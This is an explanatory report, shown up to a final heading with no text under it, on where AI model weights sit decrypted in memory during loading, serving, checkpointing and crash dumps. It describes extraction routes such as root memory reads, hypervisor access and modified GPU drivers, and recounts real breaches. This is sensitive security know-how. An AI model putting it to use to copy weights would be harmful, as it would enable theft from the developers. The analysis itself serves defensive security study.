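# Plaintext exposure of model weights during loading and computation

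## Where model weights are decrypted between storage and the GPU

A trained AI model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying for the training, and can retrain it for other purposes. Companies therefore encrypt the saved copy of the weights on disk, known as a checkpoint (encryption at rest), and the connection used to move it between machines (encryption in transit). Encryption turns readable data, or plaintext, into ciphertext, which can't be read without the key.

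Encrypting model weights on disks and networks does not protect them while a processor works on them. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large models, do arithmetic on unencrypted numbers, so the server has to decrypt the checkpoint first, and a readable copy stays in memory for as long as the model runs. Protection during this period is called encryption in use. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), a white paper from the chip maker NVIDIA, states that until recently encryption protected only data on disks and networks.

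For example, a model with one trillion weights at one byte each has a 1 TB checkpoint. Some real models have checkpoints close to this size. *FlashBoot* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to load such models quickly, reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights and an 805 GB checkpoint, or about half a byte per weight.

### The parts of a server

The server that runs the model, called the host, has two separate working memories. The CPUs and the operating system use host RAM, the main memory. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits inside the GPU package, next to the arithmetic units. On the NVIDIA system that Zhu and colleagues tested, each GPU's HBM is rated at 8 TB per second, against roughly 500 GB per second for one CPU's RAM. The weights have to end up in HBM because of this difference in speed.

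PCIe is the bus that connects GPUs, network cards and disks to the CPU. These devices use direct memory access (DMA) to read and write host RAM without the CPU copying the bytes. The IOMMU is hardware that limits which memory addresses each device can reach through DMA.

An administrator account (root, on Linux) controls the operating system and can normally read any file and any program's memory, including decrypted model weights. A hypervisor runs several virtual machines on one host and assigns physical memory to each, so it can normally read the memory of all of them. In a cloud, the customer administers a virtual machine, while the provider controls the hypervisor underneath. Many servers also contain a baseboard management controller, a small second computer for remote maintenance. Technicians who log in to it get full access to the machine, as Nertney and Mandakolathur describe.

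### From encrypted storage to host RAM

The 1 TB of weights is stored as ciphertext, and the key is usually kept in a separate key-management service. With server-side encryption, which is common in cloud storage, the provider's machines decrypt the file as they read it, then send it to the customer's host over an encrypted connection. The provider's software therefore handles the weights in plaintext. With client-side encryption, the file stays encrypted until the host decrypts it with a key it fetched itself.

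The connection normally uses TLS, the protocol behind secure web pages. TLS cuts data into records of at most 16 KB, so the host decrypts the example model in at least 61 million pieces. Each piece stays in a buffer for a fraction of a second before the download program writes it to a file. During that time the program, the operating system, an administrator and any hypervisor can read it.

Operators often keep the weights file on a local drive with its own encryption. The kernel, the core of the operating system, typically encrypts data when writing it to the drive and decrypts it when reading it back. Once the key is loaded, any program with permission to read the file receives plaintext. The Linux kernel documentation's *Filesystem-level encryption (fscrypt)*, which describes one of the encryption systems built into Linux, says that storage encryption gives limited protection, "if any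 at all", against attacks on a running machine. fscrypt relies on ordinary file permissions to keep other users out.

The kernel also keeps a plaintext copy of the files it has read in the page cache, a part of host RAM, so that the next read can skip the drive. In *Speeding up Model Loading with fastsafetensors*, Yoshimura, Chiba and colleagues (2025) loaded Bloom, a model with 176 billion weights, and the page cache grew to 328 GB, the full size of the model's files. Their test machine had 1.2 TB of RAM, enough to hold all of the 1 TB example. The copy stays in RAM until the kernel needs the space, an administrator clears it or the host restarts. On a dedicated server with memory to spare, it could stay for the whole life of the deployment. Even a discarded copy may leave traces, because the kernel generally frees such memory without wiping it, as the Linux kernel documentation notes.

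Operators have good reason to want the copy there. The table below gives the time to transfer 1 TB at speeds from several sources. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measured reads of a 16 GB model with the page cache empty and with it full. *Breaking the Ice* (2026), a study of the serving program vLLM, tested a set of four fast drives. The PCIe figure is the rating for a full-width, fifth-generation slot given in *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

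| Route | Speed | Time for 1 TB | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared network file system, first read | 34.7 MB/s | 8 hours | *Inference for Reasoning Models* |
| Local block storage, first read | 130 MB/s | 2.1 hours | *Inference for Reasoning Models* |
| Page cache, later reads | about 10 GB/s | 100 seconds | *Inference for Reasoning Models* |
| Four PCIe 5.0 drives | 25 GB/s | 40 seconds | *Breaking the Ice* |
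| One PCIe 5.0 slot | 63 GB/s | 16 seconds | You and colleagues |
| CPU-to-GPU link, NVIDIA GB300 | 185 GB/s | 5.4 seconds | Zhu and colleagues |

The two slowest rows come from strictly serialized reads on one set-up, and a large operator would read in parallel and load the weights much faster. Operators still have a clear incentive to shorten loading. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Model Loading in LLM Inference by Programmable Page Cache*, changed how the kernel fills and empties the page cache and cut loading time by up to 79 percent compared with existing methods. DeepServe, described in *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (2026), predicts which model users will want next and loads it into host RAM in advance, so a host can hold the plaintext weights of a model it is not running.

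### From host RAM to the GPU

The serving program, which answers users' requests, next loads the weights into its own memory. The standard loader for safetensors, a widely used file format for weights, maps the file into the program's address space, so the program can read the page-cache copy directly. The loader then builds the tensors (blocks of weights) one at a time in host RAM, splits them if several GPUs share the model, and sends them on. Splitting and format conversion can create more plaintext copies, mostly short-lived. Any code in the serving program, including every library it loads, can read these copies, and so can an administrator.

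The kernel might move memory pages in the middle of a copy, so the GPU driver locks them in place before the GPU reads them over PCIe by DMA. Another method sends all the data through a small, permanently locked transfer buffer, where each piece stays only until the next one overwrites it. Zhu and colleagues instead use a helper program that reads each GPU's whole share of the weights, 217 GB for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, into locked shared memory while the serving program is still starting up. Both programs can then read the same plaintext.

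If the example host has eight GPUs and places 125 GB on each, copying the weights to the GPUs takes about two seconds at the rated PCIe speed. The weights cross the bus as plaintext unless the operator has turned on confidential computing, in which the CPU and GPU encrypt this traffic and hardware blocks access by the host's other software. Loading takes much longer in practice. Zhu and colleagues found that existing loaders took 45 to 117 seconds to load DeepSeek-V4-Pro, over a link that could have moved each GPU's share in 1.2 seconds. Most of the delay came from handling tens of thousands of separate tensors.

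NVIDIA's GPUDirect Storage moves data directly between the drive and the GPU by DMA, bypassing host RAM. Yoshimura and colleagues support it as an option, since it needs particular drivers and file systems. It avoids the page-cache copy, but the data no longer passes through the CPU, where the kernel would normally decrypt it. Either the drive must decrypt the data before sending it or the GPU must decrypt it afterward.

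The weights stay in plaintext in HBM for as long as the serving program runs. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) point out in *CloakLM* that the GPU reads the weights on every pass through the model and never changes them, so HBM works as a read-only store. They add that even confidential computing controls access to HBM without encrypting its contents, because decrypting on every read would be too slow. The serving program reaches the weights through the GPU driver, so whoever controls the driver controls that access.

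Software on other machines may also have a legitimate way to read the weights. In the rack that Zhu and colleagues used, a GPU that already holds a model can export a 64-byte handle to its memory. A GPU in another server can import the handle, map that memory within about 15 milliseconds and copy 217 GB in roughly 0.3 seconds. A security service restricts this to programs that run under the same user and share a channel, so protecting the weights depends on how carefully the operator sets up those accounts.

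The last plaintext copies of the weights are in the GPU's on-chip caches and registers. Normally, only code running on the GPU can access these copies. The caches hold only a tiny part of a 1 TB model at once, and new data soon replaces each piece. *PRESERVE* (2025) speeds up serving by fetching weights from HBM into the cache just before they are needed, while the chips exchange results.

None of these steps deletes the previous copy, so after a standard load the example host can hold 1 TB of plaintext in HBM and another 1 TB in the page cache.

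### Why the GPU needs plaintext

Most of the work in running a model is matrix multiplication. Each output is a sum of products of weights and inputs:

$$y_i = \sum_j W_{ij}\, x_j$$

With weights 2 and 3 and inputs 5 and 7, the output is 2 × 5 + 3 × 7 = 31. An ordinary cipher such as AES replaces the 2 and the 3 with random-looking strings designed to have no usable relation to the original numbers. Nobody could recover 31 from the result of multiplying those strings by 5 and 7.

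Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data it cannot read, because adding or multiplying two ciphertexts gives an encryption of the sum or product of their plaintexts. This takes more computation than working on the plaintexts directly. In CKKS, the scheme favoured in recent work on language models, a ciphertext supports only a limited number of successive multiplications before the server has to refresh it through a slow operation called bootstrapping. CKKS also has no exponentials or division, so engineers approximate those functions with polynomials.

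Two measurements from 2026 show how slow it is to run a model on an encrypted prompt. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens (word fragments) through a model with 8 billion weights. This took 366.4 seconds on one NVIDIA H100 GPU, compared with 1,651.9 seconds for an earlier design adapted to the same model. The TurboFHE system of You and colleagues cut the time for the same model size and prompt length to 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight. Without encryption, several popular models start to answer a prompt of 1,000 tokens within 0.08 to 0.81 seconds, according to *InstantInfer* (2026). The comparison is loose because the models and machines differ, but the encrypted run on eight GPUs is more than thirty times slower on about an eighth of the text.

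The example model has 125 times as many weights. If the computation grew in proportion, eight H100s would need about 53 minutes to process those 128 tokens. This estimate is crude, and many models of this size use only some of their weights for each token. The software is also improving fast, and the fastest of these single-GPU results is about 17 times as fast as the slowest.

Faster software would not fix a more basic problem, which is that these systems hide the user's prompt but leave the weights readable. Fan and colleagues keep the weights in plaintext on the server and state that they do not protect them. Hiding the weights as well would mean multiplying two ciphertexts instead of a plain weight and an encrypted input, which needs an additional, computationally heavy step called key switching. The published times are therefore closer to a lower bound for anyone who wants to protect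 the model itself. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer Anthropic, concluded that homomorphic encryption was not mature enough for AI serving and that full decryption was therefore required. The 2026 figures give little reason to revise that conclusion.

### Training and serving

Training and serving both need plaintext weights, but the exposure differs. Every training step changes the weights, so a copy taken in the middle of a run is an unfinished model, though late in the run it may be nearly as good as the final one. Jain and colleagues argue that training weights are less exposed for this reason, and because they stay in a few tightly managed clusters. This argument also supports their choice to defend only serving, and it barely addresses checkpoints. Training programs save checkpoints regularly so that they don't lose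 weeks of work to a hardware failure, and each save usually sends the weights back along the loading path, from HBM through host RAM to encrypted storage. A run that saved once an hour for ninety days would do this 2,160 times. Each checkpoint would typically be larger than 1 TB, since training keeps additional numbers for every weight.

During serving, the weights no longer change, and the operator copies them to as many machines as demand requires. A hundred hosts that each run the whole example model hold 100 TB of plaintext in HBM, and up to another 100 TB in their page caches. Splitting a model across several hosts (sharding) can reduce how much each one holds. The copies may stay in place for weeks, and anyone with access during that time sees the same finished model.

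Hosts also go through the loading path repeatedly. *InstantInfer* lists the usual occasions as a request for a model that is not in memory, a burst of traffic that calls for more machines, an update, or a crash. Estimates of loading's share of startup time vary widely. Yoshimura and colleagues attributed 92 percent to it in the serving program they tested, while *Breaking the Ice* attributed only 7 to 10 percent to it in vLLM, where compilation and profiling take up much of the rest. The disagreement hardly matters for the exposure of the weights, because loading normally lasts seconds or minutes, while the copies it leaves in HBM and host RAM can last for weeks.

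## Reading weights with administrator or hypervisor access: the Jetson experiment

Naskar (2026) demonstrated in *TESSERA* how an administrator can read these copies while the model runs. The experiment used an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Xavier, a small computer for robots, vehicles and other devices that run AI models on site. With an ordinary root account, and without exploiting any flaw in the operating system, Naskar recovered byte for byte the weights of two image classifiers, ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2, and a small language model, DistilBERT-Tiny.

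The Jetson's CPU and GPU share one physical memory, so the GPU works on the weights in the same RAM that the operating system manages. An attacker therefore doesn't need to access separate HBM.

Each program uses its own virtual addresses. The kernel maintains page tables that translate these into physical addresses, the locations in the memory chips. A program can't normally reach another program's data because none of its virtual addresses lead there. However, Linux gives root an interface to physical memory that bypasses this separation.

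Naskar loaded the models with the machine-learning library PyTorch and found the physical addresses of the weights through a standard interface of NVIDIA's driver. An attacking process then read the weights directly from those addresses, which disk encryption could not have prevented. The result matched PyTorch's copy exactly.

The experiment was small, with ResNet-18 taking up only 46.8 MB, and Naskar does not say how long the copying took. Naskar was also the one who loaded the models, whereas an intruder would have to find the weights in the memory of a program that someone else had started. Many Linux systems block root from reading ordinary RAM through the physical-memory interface, but an administrator who can load new code into the kernel can get around that block. Naskar does not say how the Jetson's kernel handled such reads.

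### Decrypting inside the accelerator

Naskar's proposed defense, Tessera, is a chip design that keeps the weights encrypted in shared RAM. A circuit between the RAM and the accelerator (the GPU or a similar processor) decrypts them as they arrive. The plaintext exists only in the accelerator's on-chip memory, which holds 2 to 4 MB on the chips Naskar considered, and each piece stays there only while the accelerator needs it. Someone with root access could still read the shared RAM but would get ciphertext.

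The operating system never has access to the model's AES key. The manufacturer burns a private key into each device, and the developer uses the matching public key to encrypt the AES key together with a fingerprint of the approved application. A secure processor on the chip decrypts this package, checks the application and writes the AES key straight into the decryption circuit. An IOMMU blocks the CPU from reading the on-chip memory. When the operating system switches the accelerator to another program, the hardware first wipes that memory and the AES key, which Naskar estimates would take 5 to 10 microseconds.

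The circuit uses AES in counter mode. It encrypts a counter to produce random-looking bits, called the keystream, and combines them with the data by XOR, an operation that flips each bit where the keystream has a 1. A second XOR with the same keystream restores the original. For the 64 bytes at physical address *P*, with key *k* and a number fixed for each model (the nonce), the circuit computes the weights *M* from the ciphertext *C*:

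$$M = C \oplus \mathrm{AES}_k\big(\text{nonce} \,\|\, \lfloor P/64 \rfloor\big)$$

The circuit has *P* as soon as the accelerator requests the data, so it can compute the keystream while the memory chips are still fetching the ciphertext.

Using the address also stops the keystream from repeating. If two pieces of a model shared the keystream 1011, weights of 0110 would become 1101 and weights of 0000 would become 1011. An attacker who XORed the two ciphertexts would get 0110, the original weights. Some models contain many zeros, so Naskar requires a different counter for each 64-byte piece.

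The published formula supplies one counter for each 64-byte piece, but AES produces 16 bytes at a time, so each piece needs four. Using the same counter four times would bring back the same leak inside each piece. Numbering the 16-byte blocks would fix this, but with the 32 bits that Naskar allots to the counter, it would cut the largest possible model from 256 GiB to 64 GiB. The developer also encrypts the model before its physical addresses on a given device are known, and Naskar does not explain how the counters used for decryption would match those used for encryption.

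If only the weights are encrypted, an attacker may still be able to calculate them from a layer's inputs and outputs. These often don't fit in a few megabytes, so the accelerator would write them to shared RAM, where root could read them. In the earlier matrix example, weights 2 and 3 turned inputs 5 and 7 into 31. Someone who also saw inputs 1 and 1 produce 5 could solve for both weights. A real layer would take thousands of these input-output pairs, and accelerators often process a result further before writing it out, which makes the calculation harder. Naskar's security analysis covers four attacks but not this one. Naskar does acknowledge that the circuit can't detect altered ciphertext, so an attacker who can write to RAM could corrupt the model without reading it.

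Nobody has built the chip, so most of the overhead figures are estimates. Naskar measured the two times in the table below, using ordinary software to produce the keystream, and calculated the speeds as a share of unencrypted memory bandwidth.

| Platform | Keystream for 64 bytes | Fetch from RAM | Speed if decryption waits for the data | Speed with Tessera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel i9-12900H | 4.2 ns | 71.6 ns | 94.4% | 98.5% |
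| Jetson AGX Xavier | 16.8 ns | 43.2 ns | 72.0% | 98.5% |
| Jetson AGX Orin | 12.1 ns | 38.7 ns | 76.2% | 98.5% |

Naskar calls the modeled speeds idealized upper bounds. The circuit would occupy about 0.04 mm² of silicon and draw 90 milliwatts. Naskar also claims an advantage of up to 32 times over the memory encryption in AMD and Intel processors, on the grounds that those processors handle 4 KB at a time. That comparison is mistaken because they turn encryption on for whole 4 KB pages but encrypt and decrypt much smaller units.

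Naskar's estimates are for a memory speed of 22.4 GB per second, while the HBM described earlier runs at 8 TB per second. Scaling the estimates by that ratio gives about 14 mm² and 32 watts per GPU, and that power is small next to the hundreds of watts a data-center GPU draws. This arithmetic is crude and leaves out any check for altered data, but it casts some doubt on the claim by Jain and colleagues that encrypting HBM would slow every access too much.

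### Administrator access on a data-center server

Separate GPU memory does little to protect the weights file or the copies in host RAM. Linux lets debuggers read and change another program's memory. Ordinary users can do this only to their own programs, if at all, while root can normally do it to any program. A traditional debugger pauses the program, which the model's users might notice as a delay, but other interfaces can copy memory without pausing it. Root can use them to read tensors that the loader is preparing, or the shared copy made by Zhu and colleagues' helper program.

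These tools can't read HBM directly, but the serving program is allowed to copy its own tensors from HBM to host RAM, as training programs do whenever they save a checkpoint. Root can use a debugger to make the serving program do this.

The GPU driver gives root another way to reach the weights, because root can replace it. The driver builds the page tables for every program on the GPU and controls the engines that copy data over PCIe. Some programs use unified virtual memory, in which the CPU and GPU share one address space. Yang and Jog (2026) explain in *LÆGIS* that a driver on the CPU side helps manage its pages. When HBM runs short, this driver can move weights back to host RAM, where root can read them. On newer systems such as the GB300, the hardware lets the CPU address GPU memory directly, which makes them more like the Jetson.

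### TunnelS: copying GPU memory through the driver

Jain and colleagues cite an attack they call TunnelS as evidence that someone can copy the contents of HBM through idle PCIe capacity. In their account, the attacker works from a host that takes no part in serving the model, uses a modified NVIDIA driver and never touches the victim's machine. The original study supports only part of this.

Zhang, Allen and colleagues (2023) studied NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature in *TunneLs for Bootlegging*. MIG divides one GPU among several customers, and NVIDIA promised each of them a separate path through the memory system. They found that the customers still share the last level of the translation lookaside buffer, which stores recently used address translations. A program in one partition can crowd this buffer to slow down memory access in another, where a second program can read the delays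 as ones and zeros. On a commercial cloud, this method sent about 31 kilobits per second with roughly 99.8 percent accuracy.

This method needs a cooperating program inside the victim's partition, such as a tampered machine-learning library. It is also too slow for large models, since sending the 1 TB example would take about eight years.

Zhang and colleagues copied entire GPU memories to study the GPU's page tables. They added a function to NVIDIA's official driver that makes the GPU's copy engines send any range of its memory to the host by DMA. The modified driver ran on the machine that held the GPU. They describe the tool without giving a transfer speed or discussing idle PCIe capacity. To use it, an attacker would need root on the victim's host or some other way to control its GPU. A neighbor on another machine would not have this access by default.

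Jain and colleagues measured the speeds by repeating the copying on an NVIDIA L40S. This card uses GDDR memory on the circuit board rather than HBM, but the driver reaches both in a similar way. Copying 48 GB took about 45 seconds, or roughly 1 GB per second. The link could carry 32 GB per second, and serving used at most 6, while loading the model. At the measured copying speed, an attacker could copy the 125 GB on one of the example host's GPUs in about two minutes. If all eight GPUs sent data at once, copying the whole 1 TB might take no longer.

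The copy consists of memory pages, which the attacker has to put in order. Jain and colleagues tried different arrangements until the model gave a known correct answer, and rebuilt up to 11 GB of weights in about eight hours. An attacker with a complete copy may not need to guess the order. Zhang and colleagues' copy contained the page tables of every running GPU program, which record the virtual address of each physical page. This is a problem for defenses that scatter the weights across memory, such as Jain and colleagues' CloakLM.

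### Reading a virtual machine from the hypervisor

A cloud customer with root access inside a virtual machine does not control who reads the machine's memory from outside. The machine's operating system, called the guest, translates virtual addresses into addresses it treats as physical. The hypervisor then translates those into locations in the host's RAM. The guest cannot see this second translation.

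The hypervisor maintains the second set of tables, so it can map the same RAM into its own address space and read it. This runs no code in the guest, changes none of its data and triggers none of its permission checks, so a customer who logs every command inside the virtual machine would see nothing unusual. Weights stay the same during serving, so the hypervisor can copy them gradually while the model runs. For data that changes quickly, it might have to pause the virtual machine to get a consistent copy, and the customer could notice the pause.

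The hypervisor reads pages of memory rather than files, but the guest's page tables and kernel records are in the same RAM. Software on the host can use them to find the weights file's pages in the page cache and put them in order.

Reading HBM from the hypervisor is harder. Cloud providers often assign a whole GPU to one virtual machine, and the guest's driver operates it. The hypervisor still controls which software can reach the GPU's addresses on the PCIe bus. Zhang and colleagues describe a 1 MB window among these addresses that software can point at any part of GPU memory. A provider could in principle use this window to read HBM piece by piece, although they used it only to edit page tables from the GPU's own host.

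In a confidential virtual machine, the hardware prevents the hypervisor from reading the machine's private memory. According to the cloud provider Oracle, the processor encrypts this memory and clears its own working state whenever control passes to the hypervisor. An ordinary virtual machine has neither protection.

### Who has this access

Several ordinary jobs include these rights, though the details vary between companies.

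| Position | Usual access | Plaintext weights within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud operator | Hypervisor, firmware and remote-maintenance controller | RAM of any ordinary virtual machine on the host, and possibly GPU memory |
| Cluster administrator | Root on the hosts, including the right to replace drivers | Files, page cache, program memory and HBM |
| Support engineer | Temporary root or remote console on a faulty machine | The same as the administrator while the session lasts |
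| Intruder with stolen credentials | Whatever the account's owner has | The same as the account's owner |

A large provider can divide these rights among many people, and some providers have removed administrator logins from their hosts. The intruder is the hardest of the four to exclude, because the system gives anyone using a stolen account the same access as its owner. In two recent attacks on software developers, intruders read program memory, although they took passwords and keys rather than weights.

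In March 2025, intruders altered a GitHub Action, a reusable step in the automated jobs that build and test software, that more than 23,000 code repositories used. GitHub hides the passwords and keys for these jobs in its logs, but the program that runs a job, called the runner, needs them in plaintext. Jobs on GitHub's own Linux machines can act as root, so they can read the memory of other programs there. OSV, a database of software vulnerabilities, records that the intruders' script extracted secrets from the runner's memory and printed them in the job's log, where anyone could read them if the repository's logs were public. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, also reported that the code dumped the runner's memory.

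A year later, attackers used the same method against Trivy, Aqua Security's software vulnerability scanner. According to The Hacker News' *Trivy Security Scanner GitHub Actions Breached* (2026), an intruder stole an access token from the project around the end of February 2026. Aqua Security replaced its credentials, but the replacement was incomplete, and the attackers may have seen some of the new ones. In March they used valid credentials to redirect 75 of the 76 version labels of Trivy's GitHub Action to malicious code.

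The code searched the runner's memory for secrets, encrypted what it found and sent it to the attackers' server. The altered labels stayed active for about 12 hours, according to Xakep's *Сканер Trivy взломан в ходе атаки на цепочку поставок* (2026). Trent's *Hardening GitHub Actions and CI/CD Against 2026 Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) reports that researchers later estimated the wider campaign had exposed hundreds of thousands of credentials, and that police arrested two people in August. The campaign also reached LiteLLM, a library that many AI applications use to call language models. LeMagIT's *Trivy, KICS, LiteLLM* links it to the theft of 91.7 GB of data from the European Commission and the copying of more than 300 code repositories at Cisco.

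Passwords and keys are much easier to remove than weights, because they fit in a few lines of a log. Moving 1 TB over a 1 gigabit per second connection takes more than two hours, and a network monitor is more likely to detect it. But an intruder on a serving host may not need to copy the weights out of memory. With client-side encryption, the loading program holds both the decryption key, which is 32 bytes for AES-256, and the credentials for the storage service. If the storage service accepts requests from outside the operator's network, an intruder who reads both from the program's memory can download the encrypted checkpoint and decrypt it elsewhere.

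## Crash dumps, snapshots and checkpoints: the Microsoft signing key theft

The attackers described so far read memory on the machine where the program was running. Computers also write parts of their memory to files called memory dumps, usually so that engineers can find the cause of a crash or restart a program where it stopped. An attacker who obtains one of these files can read that memory without access to the original machine.

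In 2023, Microsoft announced that a hacking group had probably stolen one of its signing keys through a crash dump. Six months later it admitted that it had never found a dump containing the key.

### How Storm-0558 used the key

Storm-0558 is Microsoft's name for a hacking group that several investigators link to China. In May and June 2023, it broke into the email accounts of 22 organizations and more than 500 individuals, according to the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

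When a user signs in, Microsoft's identity system issues a token, a short piece of data signed with a secret key. The mail service accepts anyone who presents a correctly signed token. Storm-0558 had a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016, so it could forge tokens without its victims' passwords. The key should have worked only for personal accounts, but the mail service did not check this properly and also accepted forged tokens for company and government accounts.

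The State Department noticed the intrusion in mid-June through an alert based on a log that Microsoft provided only to customers with a premium license. Microsoft traced the tokens to the 2016 key and revoked it. The group then tried to create more tokens with the key and failed.

### Microsoft's explanation and its correction

Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (September 6, 2023) gave an account of the theft. The key belonged in an isolated production network, where staff used dedicated accounts and could not open email or browse the web. In April 2021, a program in the signing system crashed and produced a memory dump. Microsoft's software was supposed to remove keys from dumps, but a race condition, a bug that depends on the timing of events, left this key in.

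Staff who believed the dump was harmless then moved it to a debugging environment on the corporate network, which was connected to the internet. Software that scans for keys did not detect the signing key there. Storm-0558 later took over the account of an engineer who could reach that environment. Microsoft no longer had logs that could show the group copying the dump, but said this was the most probable way the group got the key.

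Microsoft corrected the account on March 12, 2024, saying it had found no dump containing the key. The race condition had affected whether a dump could leave the protected network, not whether it could contain the key. Microsoft had originally described moving the dump as consistent with standard debugging, but now said only that it had not prohibited such moves, so one could have happened. It kept its broader hypothesis that the key left the signing system through operational errors and that the group found it in the debugging environment.

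The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that Microsoft did not know how or when the group had obtained the key. Nine months after the discovery, Microsoft was still investigating 46 hypotheses, including theft by an insider when the key was created and a quantum computer that could break the encryption. In November 2023, Microsoft told the Board that soon after publishing its September post, it had realized the post was inaccurate. It did not correct the post until four months later, after repeated questions from the Board.

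There is better evidence that the group had been inside Microsoft's corporate network. Between April and August 2021, it used the account of an engineer who had joined when Microsoft bought Affirmed Networks, a networking company. Microsoft believes the group had compromised the engineer's device before the purchase. The group read internal documents and, Microsoft believes, was looking for information about identity systems. Microsoft considers this intrusion the likely origin of the 2023 theft because it knows of no other intrusion by the group, but it has no direct evidence of a connection.

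The crash dump theory is therefore a conjecture, and a weaker one than Microsoft first suggested. Microsoft had deleted the logs that might have settled the question. But its rules allowed staff to move dumps from the protected network to a less protected one, and it discovered the limitations of its scanning software only during the investigation. An AI company with similar rules could lose its weights through a crash dump even if Storm-0558 got the key by some other route.

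A theft of model weights would also be harder to recover from than the key theft, because Microsoft could revoke the stolen key, while a stolen copy of a model keeps working. A dump containing a large model would be hard to miss, though, unlike a signing key, which takes up a few kilobytes at most.

### Core dumps and kernel dumps

When a Linux program crashes, the kernel can write the program's memory to a file called a core dump. By default, the kernel leaves out memory that only mirrors a file on disk. If a loader maps the safetensors file directly, the dump therefore omits that mapping, but it includes any tensors the program has copied into its own memory. If eight processes each prepare 125 GB of the example model in host RAM, a crash while those copies are in memory could leave up to 125 GB of weights in a crashed process's dump. A crash after loading might leave almost none, because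 most of the temporary copies are gone by then.

Ordinary crash dumps don't include the GPU's own memory (HBM). *Hacking Neural Networks* (2019) notes that they mostly cover the main board's RAM. However, an operator can set NVIDIA's debugging tools to save the GPU's memory after an error, and the resulting file can contain all the weights on that GPU.

Crashes are common on large systems. *CRIUgpu* (Stoyanov, Spišaková and colleagues, 2025) cites figures showing that the training of Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion weights, on 16,000 GPUs had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or nearly eight a day. Many companies collect core dumps on a central server so that engineers can compare them. This would move any weights in the dumps off the protected host.

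If the kernel itself crashes, a small backup kernel can start and save the contents of host RAM to a local disk or another server. On a host whose page cache holds the example model, a complete dump would exceed 1 TB. Administrators usually exclude the page cache and the memory of ordinary programs, since these rarely help explain a kernel crash. Such a dump contains few weights, if any.

### Swap, hibernation and virtual machines

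When RAM runs short, the kernel can move memory that programs haven't used recently to a reserved area of the disk, called swap. It doesn't do this with the page cache, because it can read those files again. It also leaves locked memory in place, including the buffers that GPUs read by DMA, so only weights in ordinary, unlocked memory can end up in swap. They may stay on the disk after the program ends, until the kernel reuses the space. Many operators of large clusters turn swap off because it makes programs unpredictably slow.

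Hibernation saves the contents of RAM to disk so that a computer can switch off and later resume. Servers rarely hibernate, so this is a greater concern for models on laptops.

A hypervisor can save a virtual machine's RAM to a file along with its disk, as a snapshot. The saved RAM includes the guest's page cache and any copy of the weights in its programs' memory. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes how an attacker could use forensic software to search the disk and memory in such a snapshot for a model's weights, but does not test the method on a large model.

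Live migration moves a running virtual machine to another host. The hypervisor sends the machine's RAM over the network while the machine keeps running, then resends whatever changed. Weights don't change during serving, so they need to be sent only once. At 100 gigabits per second, sending 1 TB would take 80 seconds. The weights cross the network in plaintext unless the provider encrypts migration traffic, because TLS protected them only during the original download.

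Neither method normally captures HBM, which is not part of the virtual machine's RAM. Saving HBM requires support from the GPU's driver. Cloud providers often shut down a virtual machine with its own GPU instead of migrating it.

### Process checkpoints that include GPU memory

Some tools save the complete state of a running program and restart it later, sometimes on another machine. The saved state is also called a checkpoint, although it contains everything the program had in memory rather than just the weights. CRIU (Checkpoint/Restore in Userspace) is a widely used open-source tool of this kind for Linux, but it can't save GPU state by itself.

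NVIDIA's *Checkpointing CUDA Applications with CRIU* describes how the cuda-checkpoint tool blocks new work on the GPU, waits for current work to finish, copies the GPU's memory to host RAM and releases the GPU. CRIU can then save the program like any other.

The first of these steps changes who can read the weights. Doubleword's *Reverse-engineering NVIDIA's cuda-checkpoint for faster cold starts* describes a test on a program that was using 388 MiB of GPU memory. When the tool suspended the program, a new 398 MiB block appeared in the program's ordinary memory. Root can read that block with the debugging interfaces from the previous section, and a core dump would include it by default, even if nobody runs CRIU.

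Stoyanov and colleagues combined the two tools so that one operation saves both the CPU and GPU parts of a program. They tested the combination on programs training small language models. For a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights on one NVIDIA H100, the checkpoint was about 56 GB, 97 percent of it GPU memory. Saving it took 77 seconds and restoring it took 39. Across the models they tested, GPU memory made up 82 to 97 percent of the checkpoint.

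Writing that file to disk took 47 seconds, or about 1.2 GB per second. At that speed, writing the 1 TB example would take about 14 minutes. The file would also be larger than 1 TB, because serving programs set aside GPU memory for users' conversations and the checkpoint would save that too.

In 2025, the system could save a program that used several GPUs in one host, but not one spread over several hosts. A restored program also needed the same number and type of GPUs. These requirements would slow down a thief, but a thief who met them could restart the model directly, without having to put memory pages in order as Jain and colleagues did. A process checkpoint records where each piece of memory belongs, because the program can't resume without that information.

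NVIDIA has since added a way to bypass host RAM. According to NVIDIA's *CUDA Checkpointing*, the driver can map all of a program's GPU memory into another program, which then copies it to the storage it selects. AMD's driver also supports checkpoints, but Stoyanov and colleagues note that it accepts requests for them only from programs with special system privileges.

Operators have a commercial reason to make these files, because starting a serving program can take minutes and restoring one that has already started is faster. CRIU's list of developments for 2026 includes NVIDIA's Dynamo Snapshot, which speeds up the start of AI serving programs on Kubernetes, a system for managing programs across many machines. Kubernetes has supported checkpoints since version 1.25, and CRIU's *Kubernetes* page describes a tool that lets investigators inspect the memory saved in these checkpoints.

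A crash dump is unplanned, and an engineer may delete it after fixing the bug. But operators keep a fast-start snapshot for as long as they serve that version of the model, preferably on storage that many hosts can reach quickly.

### Which encryption covers the copies

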